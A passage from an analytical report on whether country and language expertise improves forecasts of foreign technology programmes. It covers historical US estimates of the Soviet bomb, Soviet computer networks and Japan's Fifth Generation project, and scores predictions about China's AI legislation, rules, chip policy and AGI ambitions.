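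By 1 September, the White House budget office had released only $618,000 of the $122 million due to Title VI and two vocational programmes combined (Education Week, 2026). On 25 September, the administration asked Congress to cancel $69.6 million of the $70.3 million for Title VI's domestic programmes (Hermes, 2026, *Trump rescinds funds from higher ed programs*). Congress normally has 45 days to consider such a request, and the government must spend the money if Congress doesn't agree. But this money was due to expire on 30 September, so the administration could let it lapse without a vote.

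*Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, considers this manoeuvre illegal. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reported that by 2 October the administration faced several lawsuits over the wider $810 million package. The precedent is discouraging for the universities because, when the administration did the same with foreign aid in 2025, the Supreme Court suspended a district court's ruling against it and the money lapsed.

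Congress had therefore formally restored the funding, but few new grants, if any, could follow unless a court intervened. In its appeal *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million*, JNCL, a group that lobbies for language teaching, warned that applicants might receive nothing. The $0.7 million the administration left untouched would pay for half of one maximum-size grant. The House Appropriations Committee has also approved a bill that would end the programme in the 2027 fiscal year, according to JNCL's *House Appropriators Vote Out Education Spending Bill With Deep Cuts*.

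### Could researchers use the interruption as an experiment?

The 2025 cancellation is useful to researchers because the students did nothing to cause it. Centres had already chosen their fellows for the coming year and sent them tentative award letters, so there should be lists of people who were good enough to win a fellowship and then lost it.

A comparison group is hard to find because every centre lost its grant. Using students whose universities replaced the money could mislead, because richer universities may also attract stronger students. A better design would compare the fellows chosen in 2025 with those chosen a year or two earlier at the same university. If training improves forecasts, the 2025 fellows should do worse than the earlier ones, and the gap should be widest at universities that replaced the least money.

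Some students who lost a fellowship will have finished their training anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can correct for this by dividing:

Effect of training = difference in average score ÷ difference in the share who completed the training

If students who lost funding score 0.005 worse on average and are 50 percentage points less likely to complete the training, the estimated effect of the training is 0.005 ÷ 0.5 = 0.01. This estimate is valid only if losing the money affected forecasts solely through the training. It would be wrong if, for instance, students who lost their fellowships also lost a good adviser or took jobs in which they stopped following foreign politics.

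The correction doesn't restore the precision the study loses. Suppose training improves a Brier score by 0.01 and people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. If everyone in one group completed the training and nobody in the other did, researchers would need about 200 people per group for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. If the groups' completion rates differed by only 50 percentage points, they would need about 800 per group. About 1,900 fellowships were lost, so a study of this size is possible, but only if researchers recruit students widely instead of limiting it to the few who become government analysts.

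They would need the award lists, a record of what each university paid, language test results from before and after the training, and several years of forecasts in which everyone answers the same questions at the same time. The existing reporting system supplies little of this. It counts participants in funded programmes, so the people who lost their funding, who matter most here, may drop out of the records. It is also too late to test how well the 2025 fellows forecast before they lost the money. The renewed cut in 2026 lengthens the interruption, which could produce a larger effect, but also removes the next year's students as a comparison group.

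If regular fellowships return, an experiment would be easier to interpret. Universities could identify applicants they rate about equally, choose among them by lottery, and ask both winners and losers to forecast the same events for the next ten years. This would measure how a fellowship affects a young person's forecasts. It could not measure the value of someone who has studied a country for twenty years, the kind of person ministries often consider hiring.

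## Past forecasts of foreign technology programmes

Historians have re-examined a few famous American forecasts of rivals' technology, though federal evaluators never checked what area specialists predicted. In the 1940s, Americans tried to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and it got one years earlier than most forecasters expected. In the 1960s, CIA analysts warned that the Soviet Union was building a national computer network, but the network never materialized. In the 1980s, two American authors warned that Japan could dominate computing with a new generation of intelligent machines. Japan built machines that worked, but hardly anyone wanted them.

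Forecasts of foreign technology programmes depend on three separate judgments. Technical feasibility is whether anyone could make the technology work. Stated intention is what a government says it will do, which isn't always what its scientists recommend. Capacity is whether the country can carry out the plan, given its materials, factories, money and politics.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the official American forecasts back to October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates thought it "almost certain" that there would be no bomb before 1951. If "almost certain" means 95 per cent, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of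 the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The agency repeated those dates five days before the test. According to Burr (2009), it gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

The analysts had plenty of topic expertise. They were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the American wartime bomb project. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began. The analysts therefore worked from what they thought they could measure, mainly uranium and industrial capacity, and based their timetable for the Soviet project on the American one.

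Analysts expected a lack of good uranium ore to slow the Soviet bomb project. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a trust run by General Leslie Groves, who had led the American project, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while the best Western ore contained 50 per cent or more. The analysts were right that poor ore would slow the project, but they took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys and didn't know that Soviet engineers were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

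The analysts also had evidence that their figures were too low. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied two large plutonium reactors, but rejected this because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for such a programme. They should have concluded that their ore figure was too low, since it was a guess and the shipments had been observed. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have been uncomfortable with reports from secret sources, in which case their training contributed to the mistake.

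The American timetable was a better guide than Steury allows. In June 1947, the analysts assumed that, at worst, the Soviet Union had just reached the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, with one small reactor. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after that. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the "absolute lower limit" in the analysts' report. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up in December 1946, and 31 months later was July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test. The match is partly luck, because spying sped up the Soviet project by a year or two and poor ore slowed it.

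Gordin collected most of the other forecasts in the table below. Irving Langmuir's comes from Time's *Science* column, and the Soviet specialists' from *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a Marginal Revolution blog post about Gordin's book on the subject.

| Forecaster | When | Background | Bomb expected | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Physicist on the American project | 1951 | About 2 |
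| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | Engineer, head of the American project | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 |
| Irving Langmuir | 1946 | Chemist who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945 | Possibly 1949 | 0 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Physicists | About 1951 | About 2 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | Physicist, head of a wartime bomb laboratory | 1952 at the earliest | At least 2 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Physicists and engineers | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 |
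| "Many Kremlinologists" | 1948 | Soviet specialists | 1953 to 1958 | 4 to 9 |

Szilard's 1945 guess about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was closer than the CIA's 1948 estimate, although the CIA had far more information. A generalist could have done better than both by assuming that the Soviet Union would start in August 1945 and take as long as the United States, which Gordin puts at three and a half years. That would have given a date of early 1949. But Germany, the only other country to have tried, had failed, so relying on the American figure would have been bold.

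The Soviet specialists did worse than everyone in the table except Groves. The only direct evidence on regional expertise in this case is that one second-hand report, which gives no names or reasons. Some first-hand knowledge of the country seems to have helped. Many of the physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos, and Langmuir came back from his visit impressed by Soviet science. Groves, by contrast, had a poor opinion of Soviet scientists and engineers.

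However, Gordin thinks that the physicists came closer for the wrong reason. They treated the physics as the hard part, when the real obstacles were the ones that worried Groves, which were scarce uranium, ruined industry and the needs of a poor population. Nobody allowed for how far Stalin could override these obstacles. He could take resources from civilians without facing unrest, and take factories from Eastern Europe. The CIA told Truman in a memo that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, but it did not change its forecast date. Someone who knew how Stalin dealt with delays might have predicted an earlier one.

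Vague wording made the forecasts look better than they were. Gordin points out that "having the bomb" could mean anything from knowing how to make one to owning a stockpile, and that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. After the Soviet test, the CIA's director told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". The error was about ten months from the earliest date the agency had given, and nearly four years from the date it had considered most probable.

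### The Soviet computer network

Analysts had almost nothing to read about the bomb, but they had more than they could use about Soviet computing. In the 1950s, reform-minded Soviet scientists championed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In October 1961, some of them published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which proposed linking regional computer centres into a single system that would manage the whole economy. The Communist Party's new programme also promised that computers would be widely used in industry and planning.

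*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), an essay by the historian Slava Gerovitch in Baltic Worlds, describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. Its head, John J. Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other senior officials on 15 October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by "self-teaching computers". According to a 1964 CIA report, architects were already drawing up plans for the network's Moscow headquarters. In another report, in January 1965, the agency predicted regional links between computer centres by 1967.

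The Moscow institute responsible for designing the system had no building of its own until the mid-1970s. It received its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school, and its first network consisted of two machines.

The analysts do not seem to have misread their Russian sources. The CIA's 1964 report on Soviet artificial intelligence research drew mainly on openly published Soviet work, and the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) lists new institutes in six cities, new journals and conference papers. Its most alarming figure was the number of computer centres that might join the network, which had risen from 240 to 350 in a year, though most centres had only one machine. A footnote describes the extra 110 as "built or identified" that year, so some of them may have already existed before analysts found them.

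This report was more careful than the agency's reputation suggests. It described the network as a plan at "an early stage" and relayed American visitors' impression that most Soviet work on computer control was still being planned or used computers only to process and display data for human operators. It still concluded that the programme as a whole was accelerating.

The obstacles to a Soviet national computer network were mainly political, as Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. Computers that made economic decisions would have taken power from officials. Those officials rarely had to reject the plan, because they could keep reviewing, revising and reorganising it until it failed. The Defence Ministry was building its own network and refused to share it with the economists. It was getting all the money it asked for and feared that cooperation would leave both sides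 with nothing. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes numerous failed attempts to build a national network between 1959 and 1989, and contrasts them with the American ARPANET, which had good state funding and researchers who worked together. The design may also have been at fault. Times Higher Education's review of the book describes the most complete Soviet proposal as rigid and centrally directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks being developed in the West.

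A simple calculation shows how a good reader of published plans can raise a false alarm. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that the leadership supports a network. The network also needs money, the cooperation of other ministries and enough computers, and each of these has a 50 per cent chance if the earlier steps succeed. The chance that the country builds it is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

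If the analyst reads every Soviet journal and becomes certain of the leadership's support, the figure rises only to 0.125. Most of the uncertainty is about what happens inside the ministries, which the journals barely covered. The analysts also seem to have overestimated the probability of the leadership's support, because much of what they read came from scientists campaigning for the network. Readers of Chinese AI plans have the same problem when a scholar's proposal looks like official policy.

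The people who judged the Soviet work correctly were mostly technical experts. In November 1962, President Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel to compare Soviet and American work. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who joined it, had already dismissed Soviet mathematical planning as no more than American companies were doing for themselves. He noted that Soviet officials were collecting masses of data that nobody knew how to use. Another participant, Herbert Simon, later called the CIA's report "a fairy story". The panel's scepticism is more credible because, as Simon pointed out, its members stood to gain from endorsing the report, since a Soviet threat would have brought money for American AI research.

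The panel did have some knowledge of the country. One of its computer scientists, Willis Ware of RAND, had toured Soviet computing centres in 1959. Seeing the machines may have been more useful than another year of reading about them.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The ten-year plan was to build computers that used many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the next era of computing and called for a US national effort in response. They admitted that the project might not meet all its goals, but thought that even partial success could win Japan the market.

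Feigenbaum was a leading expert on this kind of AI and had met the people running the project, but neither author was a Japan specialist. They were impressed by the ministry's record of helping Japanese companies catch up with American ones, for example in memory chips. But that record came from industries in which engineers knew what they had to make and needed to make it better or more cheaply, whereas nobody knew how to make a computer that understood ordinary language.

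Other technical experts were less impressed, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who attacked the book's claims about intelligent machines in a 1983 review. The Japan specialist J. Marshall Unger, an American linguist who studied Japanese, also doubted the project. In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), he argued that Japan was betting on AI largely because its writing system, with thousands of characters, was so hard to use on ordinary computers, a problem he didn't expect AI to solve.

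Unger was right about the project, and few computer scientists could have made his argument. But he published it five years into the project, when much more was known than in 1983. He also underestimated a simpler solution, software that turns typed syllables into characters, which made ordinary computers practical for Japanese. And one linguist's forecast doesn't show what Japan specialists in general expected.

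The main project ended in 1992. Its researchers had built working parallel computers, one with 512 processors, but not machines that could converse or reason as the early publicity had promised. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap enough that few companies wanted specialised ones, and the ministry gave the project's software away. Feigenbaum later led an American panel that visited Japan to assess its work on AI. In its 1993 report, the panel praised the project's research on parallel computing but found that it had little effect on industry.

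### Feasibility, intention and capacity

The table shows where the main American warnings or estimates went wrong.

| Programme | Technical feasibility | Stated intention | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Right, since the United States had already built one | Right, since few doubted that Stalin wanted one | Underestimated |
| Soviet network | Partly wrong, since computers could be linked but nobody knew how to run an economy with them | Overestimated, because scientists' proposals looked like settled policy | Overestimated |
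| Fifth Generation | Overestimated | Right | Mostly right, since Japan funded the project and built the machines |

A forecaster needs topic expertise to judge feasibility, but it doesn't guarantee a good judgment. Feigenbaum knew more about expert systems than almost anyone and was too optimistic about them. His field also stood to gain from an American response, so a government might do well to ask experts who have less to gain from the answer.

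Interpreting stated intentions requires regional expertise beyond knowing the language. The CIA's analysts could read what Soviet scientists wrote about the network, but they also needed to know how much those scientists' support counted when a ministry objected.

Judging whether a country can carry out a technology programme takes both technical and regional expertise. A geologist or an industrial engineer can estimate how much uranium the country can produce, while a specialist in its politics can say what its leaders can force through and what officials can block. Forecasters in the 1940s underestimated the Soviet Union's ability to build an atomic bomb because they overlooked Stalin's power to commandeer resources. In the 1960s, they overlooked the ministries' power to obstruct and so overestimated the state's ability to build a computer network. Someone who had concluded from the bomb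 that the Soviet Union could build whatever it decided to build would have been badly wrong about the network.

Regional specialists would not necessarily have avoided these errors. The Soviet specialists of 1948 were in a good position to judge Stalin's power, yet their forecasts were later than the CIA's. It is easy to see in hindsight which kind of knowledge was missing in these cases, but that doesn't show that the people who had it would have used it well.

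These cases also can't show how often such forecasts fail, because historians picked them with hindsight, as they picked the people who foresaw the Soviet collapse. Accurate forecasts attract less attention. In 1964, for example, the United States publicly predicted China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it happened. If American analysts had made 100 forecasts of foreign technology and got 90 right, someone looking for famous failures could still pick three from the ten they got wrong. For the same reason, the cases can't show whether misjudging capacity is more common than misjudging feasibility.

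Calculating an error rate requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. Tetlock's proliferation study had one because its participants rated a fixed set of countries in advance. The American estimate of October 1946 could provide another. Only one paragraph covered the Soviet atomic bomb, and the rest covered other Soviet weapons programmes, so a historian could check all of its forecasts, including the forgotten ones.

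## Predictions of China's AI policy and what happened

Analysts, journalists and lawyers have been predicting China's AI policy in public for several years, and by late 2026 events had settled many of their predictions. We can't calculate an error rate from these predictions, just as we can't from the stories of the Soviet bomb and computer network. But most of the forecasters left dated texts, and many clearly worked from Chinese sources. Hardly any gave a probability, so most predictions can only be scored as right, wrong or too vague to judge.

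### Social credit: describing and predicting

In June 2014, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. Many foreign politicians and journalists came to believe that China was about to give every citizen a single score for good behaviour. In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence warned that China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" in place by 2020.

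People who read the Chinese documents found the social credit plan more mundane. Jeremy Daum, an American legal scholar who runs the website China Law Translate, explained that it mostly concerned records of whether companies and people had obeyed the law, and blacklists kept by separate agencies. The courts, for example, list people who refuse to pay their debts. Some cities tried points schemes, and the company behind the payment service Alipay had a private score, which foreign reports often confused with the national plan. At the end of 2020, China had no national score for citizens.

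Daum's correction to descriptions of social credit also improved forecasts. Someone who believed the press reports and gave a 90 per cent chance of a national score by 2020 would have a Brier score of 0.81, while someone who read the documents and said 5 per cent would score 0.0025. However, a person who had never heard of social credit and predicted no change would have done just as well as the reader of the documents, because only people following the story could make the mistake that knowing Chinese prevented.

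It was harder to predict whether Beijing would finish what it had actually planned. The 2014 plan called for basic laws on social credit by 2020, but the government didn't publish a draft until November 2022. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), doesn't list such a law, even among the bills at an early stage. Someone who understood the 2014 plan perfectly and trusted its dates would still have been wrong about when the laws would pass.

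### The AI law that never arrived

In 2023, the State Council put an AI law in its annual legislative plan. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the item as preparing a draft for review. Other reports made the law sound further along. Feng (2023) wrote in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* that the plan included submitting a draft, and the state-run Global Times put the coming review in its headline, *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature*.

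The plan put the AI law among bills that the State Council, China's cabinet, would "prepare to submit" (预备提请). The two characters 预备 ("prepare to") make this a weaker promise than "submit" (提请). The 2024 plan used the same words, but *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, said that the State Council "will submit" the draft that year. Anyone who could read the original and knew how these plans work had good reason to doubt that it would.

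Forecasters who read Chinese were not always right, though. Sheehan drew on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork for *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Sheehan cautioned that there were no firm deadlines, but thought a draft law could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. That would have put a finished law between mid-2024 and mid-2026. A month later, in DigiChina's forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the translation of the scholars' draft, expected a "lengthy and complicated process". Bird & Bird, an international law firm, warned in a guide covering events up to March 2025 that the final law might take years.

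| Forecaster | Date | Access to Chinese sources | Prediction | Result by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng | 2023 | Reporter in Beijing | A draft in 2023 | Wrong |
| Sheehan | July 2023 | Researcher using Chinese sources | Possibly a draft in late 2023 or 2024 | Too early |
| Zhou | August 2023 | Researcher using Chinese sources | A long process | Right, but gave no date |
| Akin Gump | April 2024 | Unclear | A draft submitted in 2024 | Wrong |
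| Bird & Bird | About March 2025 | Unclear | Possibly years until a final law | Right so far |
| "No change" | Every year | None needed | No official draft this year | Right every year |

Sheehan and DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, both knew the Chinese system well, but they compared the AI law with different precedents. Sheehan thought China was following the path that led from narrow internet rules to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, only faster. Webster compared it with the privacy law, which took effect in 2021, 16 years after the scholars' draft. Generalists also have trouble deciding which past cases are similar, and regional expertise gave Sheehan and Webster good arguments for different answers.

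A crude forecast based on Webster's example would have done well. If a law takes 16 years, the chance that it arrives in any one year is about 1 in 16, or 6 per cent, and that forecast scores 0.004 each year the law doesn't arrive. Someone who read "will submit" as an 80 per cent chance would score 0.64. But these yearly results all come from one stalled bill, so they count as little more than one observation.

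### Which promises to believe

A careful reader of the Chinese legislature's 2026 plan can see that an AI law is not among the 34 bills it schedules, 15 of which lawmakers had already begun to consider and 19 of which are new. The plan lists AI further down, in a preparatory group that also includes 22 named laws, as one of several subjects on which the relevant bodies should do research and drafting. Lawmakers will take these up "as circumstances allow" (视情).

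On 6 November 2026, the legislature adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and a revised water law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). All four were on the list of 34. At the same session, lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but they passed no AI law.

Someone relying on English sources would have been less well informed. The official summary, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), does not mention AI. *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), a report by the regulatory news service MLex on the cabinet's separate plan, gives the impression that China was about to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. Both are accurate, but neither mentions that the legislature had left such legislation off its schedule.

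Officials have repeatedly promised to speed up work on AI legislation. In March, the justice minister said that China would accelerate research on it, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). A vice-minister made a similar promise in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that an official at the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, while noting that China still had no national AI law. The November promise left out the word "research". A reader trained to notice such changes, as the wartime analysts of German propaganda were, might conclude that the work had moved past the research stage, but the change might only mean that a different agency was speaking. The legislature's plan for 2027 will be a better guide, because moving AI to the scheduled list would be a real increase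 in priority.

Specialists have read the delay differently. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) reported that the law had not moved up the cabinet's list of priorities that year. According to the legal guide Chambers, lawmakers have turned away from a standalone law, but the November promise makes that look premature. A forecaster who expected the law every year would have scored badly, though putting its chance at zero now may also be a mistake.

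### Rules that arrived within months

Chinese agencies make rules much faster than the legislature passes laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can issue binding measures with other ministries without a legislative vote. It published draft rules on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 11 April 2023, and the final version came out that July.

| Rules | Draft | Final version | Time taken |
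|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | 4 months |
| Synthetic images, video and text | January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 months |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 months |
| Human-like AI companions | December 2025 | April 2026 | 3½ months |

The first two rows were enough for a useful forecast in April 2023. Both drafts had become final within a year. A common rule of thumb adds one success and one failure to the record, making it three out of four, which gives the next draft a 75 per cent chance of also becoming final within a year. A forecaster who gave that probability would have scored 0.0625. But some drafts take longer, such as the network data regulations, which China published in draft in November 2021 and didn't finish until September 2024.

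An outsider can forecast the timing of China's AI rules quite well after learning only that agencies issue rules and the legislature passes laws. An outsider who treated the two as the same would have been too confident about the law or too doubtful about the rules.

Predicting what the final generative AI rules would contain was harder. The draft required training data and chatbot output to be true and accurate, which Sheehan considered a potentially insurmountable hurdle. The final rules were much less restrictive. Teng (2023) reported that experts thought Beijing had diluted them to encourage Chinese companies. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* lists four major changes, including an exemption for research and for services that organisations develop for their own use. A forecast that the regulator would adopt its draft largely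 unchanged would have been wrong.

The signs that China would soften its AI rules were in Chinese-language sources. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly. The planning agency signed the final rules second, ahead of five other bodies, which suggests that officials concerned with growth had gained influence over the rules. Sheehan was following the debate at the time, and in his paper of 10 July 2023 he described how policymakers were trying to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. He didn't say which side would win, and the softer rules appeared a few days later.

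Sheehan had corrected the misconception that Xi Jinping personally decides every policy. By tracing individual provisions back to think tanks and academics, he showed that AI policy was open to debate. Anyone who accepted this should have given a softer final text a better than even chance. Sheehan's description could therefore have supported a good forecast, but nobody seems to have written one down.

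Following local sources can also reveal the answer to a forecasting question before it opens. When RAND opened its question on Chinese AI measures taking effect in 2025, regulators had already adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content that would take effect that September. If the law firm's tracker included them, someone who knew about the rules could have answered "yes" on the first day with near certainty. The revised Cybersecurity Law would not have counted, because it took effect on 1 January 2026.

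### Does control follow confidence?

In Singer and Sheehan's theory, China's leaders loosen AI rules to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten them to reassert control when they feel strong. A healthy economy also makes tightening easier, because the government can disrupt companies with less risk. The table summarises the four periods Singer and Sheehan describe.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
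|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | About 6.5 per cent a year | Few rules, heavy investment |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 2.3 per cent in 2020, 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1 per cent in 2022, 5.4 per cent in 2023 | Looser rules |
| From early 2025 | Strong, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Uncertain |

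Singer and Sheehan argue that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that technological confidence and the economy had pushed policy in different directions. Their figures don't quite support this. In the first period, growth was healthy while China thought it was behind, and the crackdown began in a year of very slow growth. Technological confidence alone fits the first three periods better. That simpler theory also makes a clearer forecast, that control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success. But Singer and Sheehan defined the periods after seeing what happened in them, so only events after July 2025 are a real test.

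Some of those events do look like tightening. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reported in October 2025 that lawmakers were revising the law to balance AI development and security. The law's new article on AI calls for stronger supervision as well as support for innovation, but it sets no detailed obligations, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne blog describes as the first in the world dedicated to such services. That July, news outlets reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models.

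However, the comprehensive law remained in the preparatory group. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that heads of Chinese AI companies at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai said they had faced no pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, the numbers that let others run a model themselves. It suggests that the companies may not have known about the plans, that officials may disagree, or that the proposed limits may be narrower than earlier reports implied.

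Nothing so far has contradicted the theory, but this is weak evidence for it, because the theory is compatible with either tightening or loosening when confidence is high and the economy is weak. A forecast that China would continue as before, with narrow rules every year or so and no general law, would have been right about nearly everything except the possible export limits. Counting new rules is a poor test, since even the loose period produced a major set of them. Comparing drafts with final texts would be a better one. If Singer and Sheehan are right, regulators should weaken drafts less when they feel confident than they did in 2023. The draft and final rules on AI companions would be a good first case, ideally compared by readers who don't know the theory.

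### Answers to American chip controls

The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Singer and Sheehan recall that the controls then looked like a major, even existential, threat to Chinese AI. The controls' early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the leading American supplier, designed new chips that complied with the rules.

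Beijing was slower to impose its own controls. In July 2023, it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told the *China Daily* that this was "just a start". He was right. China restricted graphite that autumn and antimony in 2024, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements. It announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them for a year after Xi met President Trump.

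Wei knew the ministry from the inside, but the statement was also a threat. Chinese officials had good reason to make Washington expect more controls, whether or not they had decided on any, so a reader had to judge whether the threat was credible. A generalist could soon have predicted further controls without Wei's inside knowledge. The ban of December 2024 came a day after new American chip controls, and the rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. By then, export controls were no longer rare, as they had been a decade earlier, and a forecaster could use their past frequency to estimate the chance of more. However, the pattern was little help in predicting how broad the October controls would be or how soon Beijing would suspend them.

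Forecasts about Nvidia were less successful. In July 2025, Washington allowed the company to resume sales to China of the H20, one of the chips it had designed to comply with US export controls. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The policy rested on the assumption that Beijing would let them buy it. Within weeks, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials were urging companies to avoid the chip.

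Lutnick is not a China specialist, but specialists do not seem to have done much better. Singer and Sheehan's paper, published that same month, treated the shortage of H20 chips as a US action against China and did not raise the possibility that Beijing would reject the chips. A forecast of no change would also have been wrong, since Chinese companies had been buying as many Nvidia chips as they could.

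The outcome was less clear after December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Chinese authorities held up purchases at first, then reportedly approved some with conditions. In the summer of 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign chips of Nvidia's newer Blackwell class, which they accessed through partners abroad. The answer to "Will China buy Nvidia chips?" therefore depends on the chip, the buyer and the country where the chip is located. A specialist could help a ministry most by pointing this out before anyone estimated a probability.

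### Would China race for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would make extraordinary efforts to compete once it recognised the importance of AGI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026, nationalises AI research and starts concentrating the country's best chips at one enormous site beside a nuclear power station. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project are known for their knowledge of AI rather than of China.

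Singer and Sheehan instead described a government whose main aim was to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services, under a campaign called "AI+". China specialists did not all agree, and in 2025 ChinaTalk published a debate on the subject between a "believer" and a "skeptic".

By the summer of 2026, the specialists' predictions looked closer to what had happened, though a forecast of no change would also have been right. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Regulators were still concerned mainly with controlling information. There was no public sign of nationalised research or a single national site for chips.

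The AI forecasters were not entirely wrong, though. DeepSeek had become partly state-owned, some of its employees had reportedly handed in their passports, and Beijing was considering limits on model exports. These are steps towards the scenario but fall far short of it. *AI 2027* also described one plausible future rather than giving a set of probabilities, so missing one date does not refute it.

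The evidence for the specialists is also weaker than it seems. Graylin and colleagues mostly spoke to people at companies, who may not know what the leadership intends and have good reason to play down a race while asking Washington to take them off its blacklists. If China had a secret programme, they would have been unlikely to learn of it at a conference in Shanghai. The opposing forecast, that China will wake up eventually, can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline.

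The two groups were partly answering different questions. China specialists were describing what the government wanted, while AI forecasters were predicting how it would react to AI that didn't yet exist. If Beijing sees much more capable systems and concludes that AGI is close, its past priorities may be a poor guide to how it reacts. Forecasting China's chipmaking also requires combining different kinds of knowledge. Chinese contacts told Graylin's group that usable domestic EUV machines were about five years away, while RAND's crowd gave China a 45 per cent chance of meeting an earlier deadline.

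### The European Union's delay

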